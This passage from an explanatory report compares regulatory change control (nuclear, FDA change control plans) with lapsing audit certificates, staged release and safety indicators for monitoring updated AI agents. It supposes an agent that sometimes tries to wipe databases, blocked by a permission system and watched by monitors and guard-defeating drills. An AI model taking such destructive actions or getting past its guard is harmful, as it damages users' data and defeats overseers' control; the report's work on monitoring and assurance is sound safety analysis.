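British nuclear operators must classify each modification by its importance to safety, and ONR can require them to get its consent before starting work or moving to the next stage. In the United States, a plant can make some changes without the regulator's approval, but it needs approval if, among other things, the change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident it has already analysed, or make a new type of accident possible. Operators can judge this by comparing the change with a detailed safety analysis, but few AI developers could say whether a retrained model makes a new type of accident possible.

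The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has gone furthest in approving changes in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the plan describes the intended modifications to an AI device and how the manufacturer will assess them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

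FDA's current guidance, which is not legally binding, is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It follows a 2023 draft and a 2024 final version, which King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* describes as largely consistent with each other.

A likely example is GE HealthCare's MIM Contour, software for planning cancer treatment. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) presents the software's clearance as regulators letting medical AI change without restarting approval, which suggests that the clearance includes such a plan. A plan for software that outlines organs on scans might let the maker retrain it on new images if each version matches doctors' outlines at least as well as the last.

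Change control plans reduce regulatory review, but the manufacturer still has to test every version, so the 3/(rT) limit still applies. A test set of 1,000 scans can reveal a drop in typical accuracy, but even with no failures it can't support a claimed failure rate below 0.3%.

The plans also depend on a device having a defined medical purpose, so they are hard to copy for a general-purpose model. The FDA is still working out how to handle generative AI. In August it asked for public comments on how to assess devices that use it before they reach the market and how to monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

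### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check each part of an AI company as often as it changes:

| Pace of change | Examples | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Governance, safety culture, incident response | Once or twice a year |
| In distinct steps | Training runs, releases, serious incidents | After each one |
| Constant | The live model's behaviour, its settings, how people use it | Continuously, with automated monitoring |

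They also want certificates to lapse when their assumptions fail. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone reviewed it.

There is no agreed definition of a material change. One option is to base it on how long retesting takes. If the target is one failure in a million tasks and a retest takes seven hours, the certificate could lapse with every new version. With a target of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, the same rule would leave the agent permanently uncertified, because new versions would arrive before retesting finished. The developer would then have the same incentive as Boeing to call its changes minor.

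A strict rule could also delay urgent repairs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends reviewing and reissuing the assurance case after each design change, but points out that leaving the system unchanged may be riskier if someone has found a critical flaw. A developer that finds a way around its agent's permission system should not have to wait for a new certificate before fixing the flaw. It could restrict the agent immediately, since removing access needs much less evidence than adding it.

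### Staged release and monitoring

Developers can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it to a few users first. Suppose the new agent starts with 1% of the traffic, or 100,000 tasks a day, and wipes no databases in 30 days. Those 3 million tasks support an upper limit of 10⁻⁶ on the failure rate per task. At full traffic, an agent failing at that rate would wipe ten databases a day. More generally, if the next stage has ten times as many tasks as all earlier stages combined, it could have about 30 failures and still be consistent with a clean record so far.

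*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more careful version called confidence bootstrapping. At each stage, assessors use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower limit on the probability that the system will operate for a set future period without a failure. Deployment starts small, and accumulated safe operation justifies stronger predictions.

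The method depends on good prior evidence. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor who starts with almost no evidence should give a system only an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. Dividing that further period into smaller stages doesn't improve the chance of completing it without failure, although it gives the developer more opportunities to stop.

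Counting failures in service is also too slow for rare harms. If an update raised the agent's rate from one wiped database a year to ten, the first wipe would come after about five weeks on average, more than halfway through the version's 60 days. Even then, the developer couldn't be sure the rate had changed, because an agent that met its target would have a 10% chance of failing in the same five weeks.

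Events that come before a failure are more informative. If the agent tries to wipe records on one task in a million, the permission system blocks about ten attempts a day. A doubling to 20 a day would stand out within two days, before any database was lost.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) applies this idea to an aircraft that uses machine learning to find its way while taxiing. A safety barrier must disengage the learned system when the aircraft strays too far from its intended position. In one example, the barrier meets its requirement if it fails at most twice over ten or more taxi operations. If operators start to allow larger deviations, the monitor should keep counting violations of the original limit, or the looser practice will hide the added risk. In another example, the updated risk exceeds the target even though nobody has been harmed.

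Such measurements are sometimes called safety performance indicators. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes them as a way to monitor whether the claims in a safety argument remain valid. For an AI agent, useful indicators include changes in the mix of tasks, the number of blocked actions and the results of drills in which testers try to get past the guard. Aviation offers little detailed guidance to borrow, as *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* finds that its advice on AI in service remains vague or leaves the work to developers and operators.

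For a harm such as an accident that kills 100 people, developers can't use failures in service to make up for the missing tests. The 3/p rule requires 3/p uses without a failure, and a system that failed at exactly the permitted rate, p, would cause three such accidents on average over that many uses. Through monitoring, the developer can still check the assumptions behind an argument made before release, and shut the agent down if attempts become more common or a drill defeats the guard. This works only if there are warning signs and time to act on them. A model that gives one user working instructions for a weapon may do the damage in a single answer, so the developer needs convincing evidence before release or has to withhold the capability.
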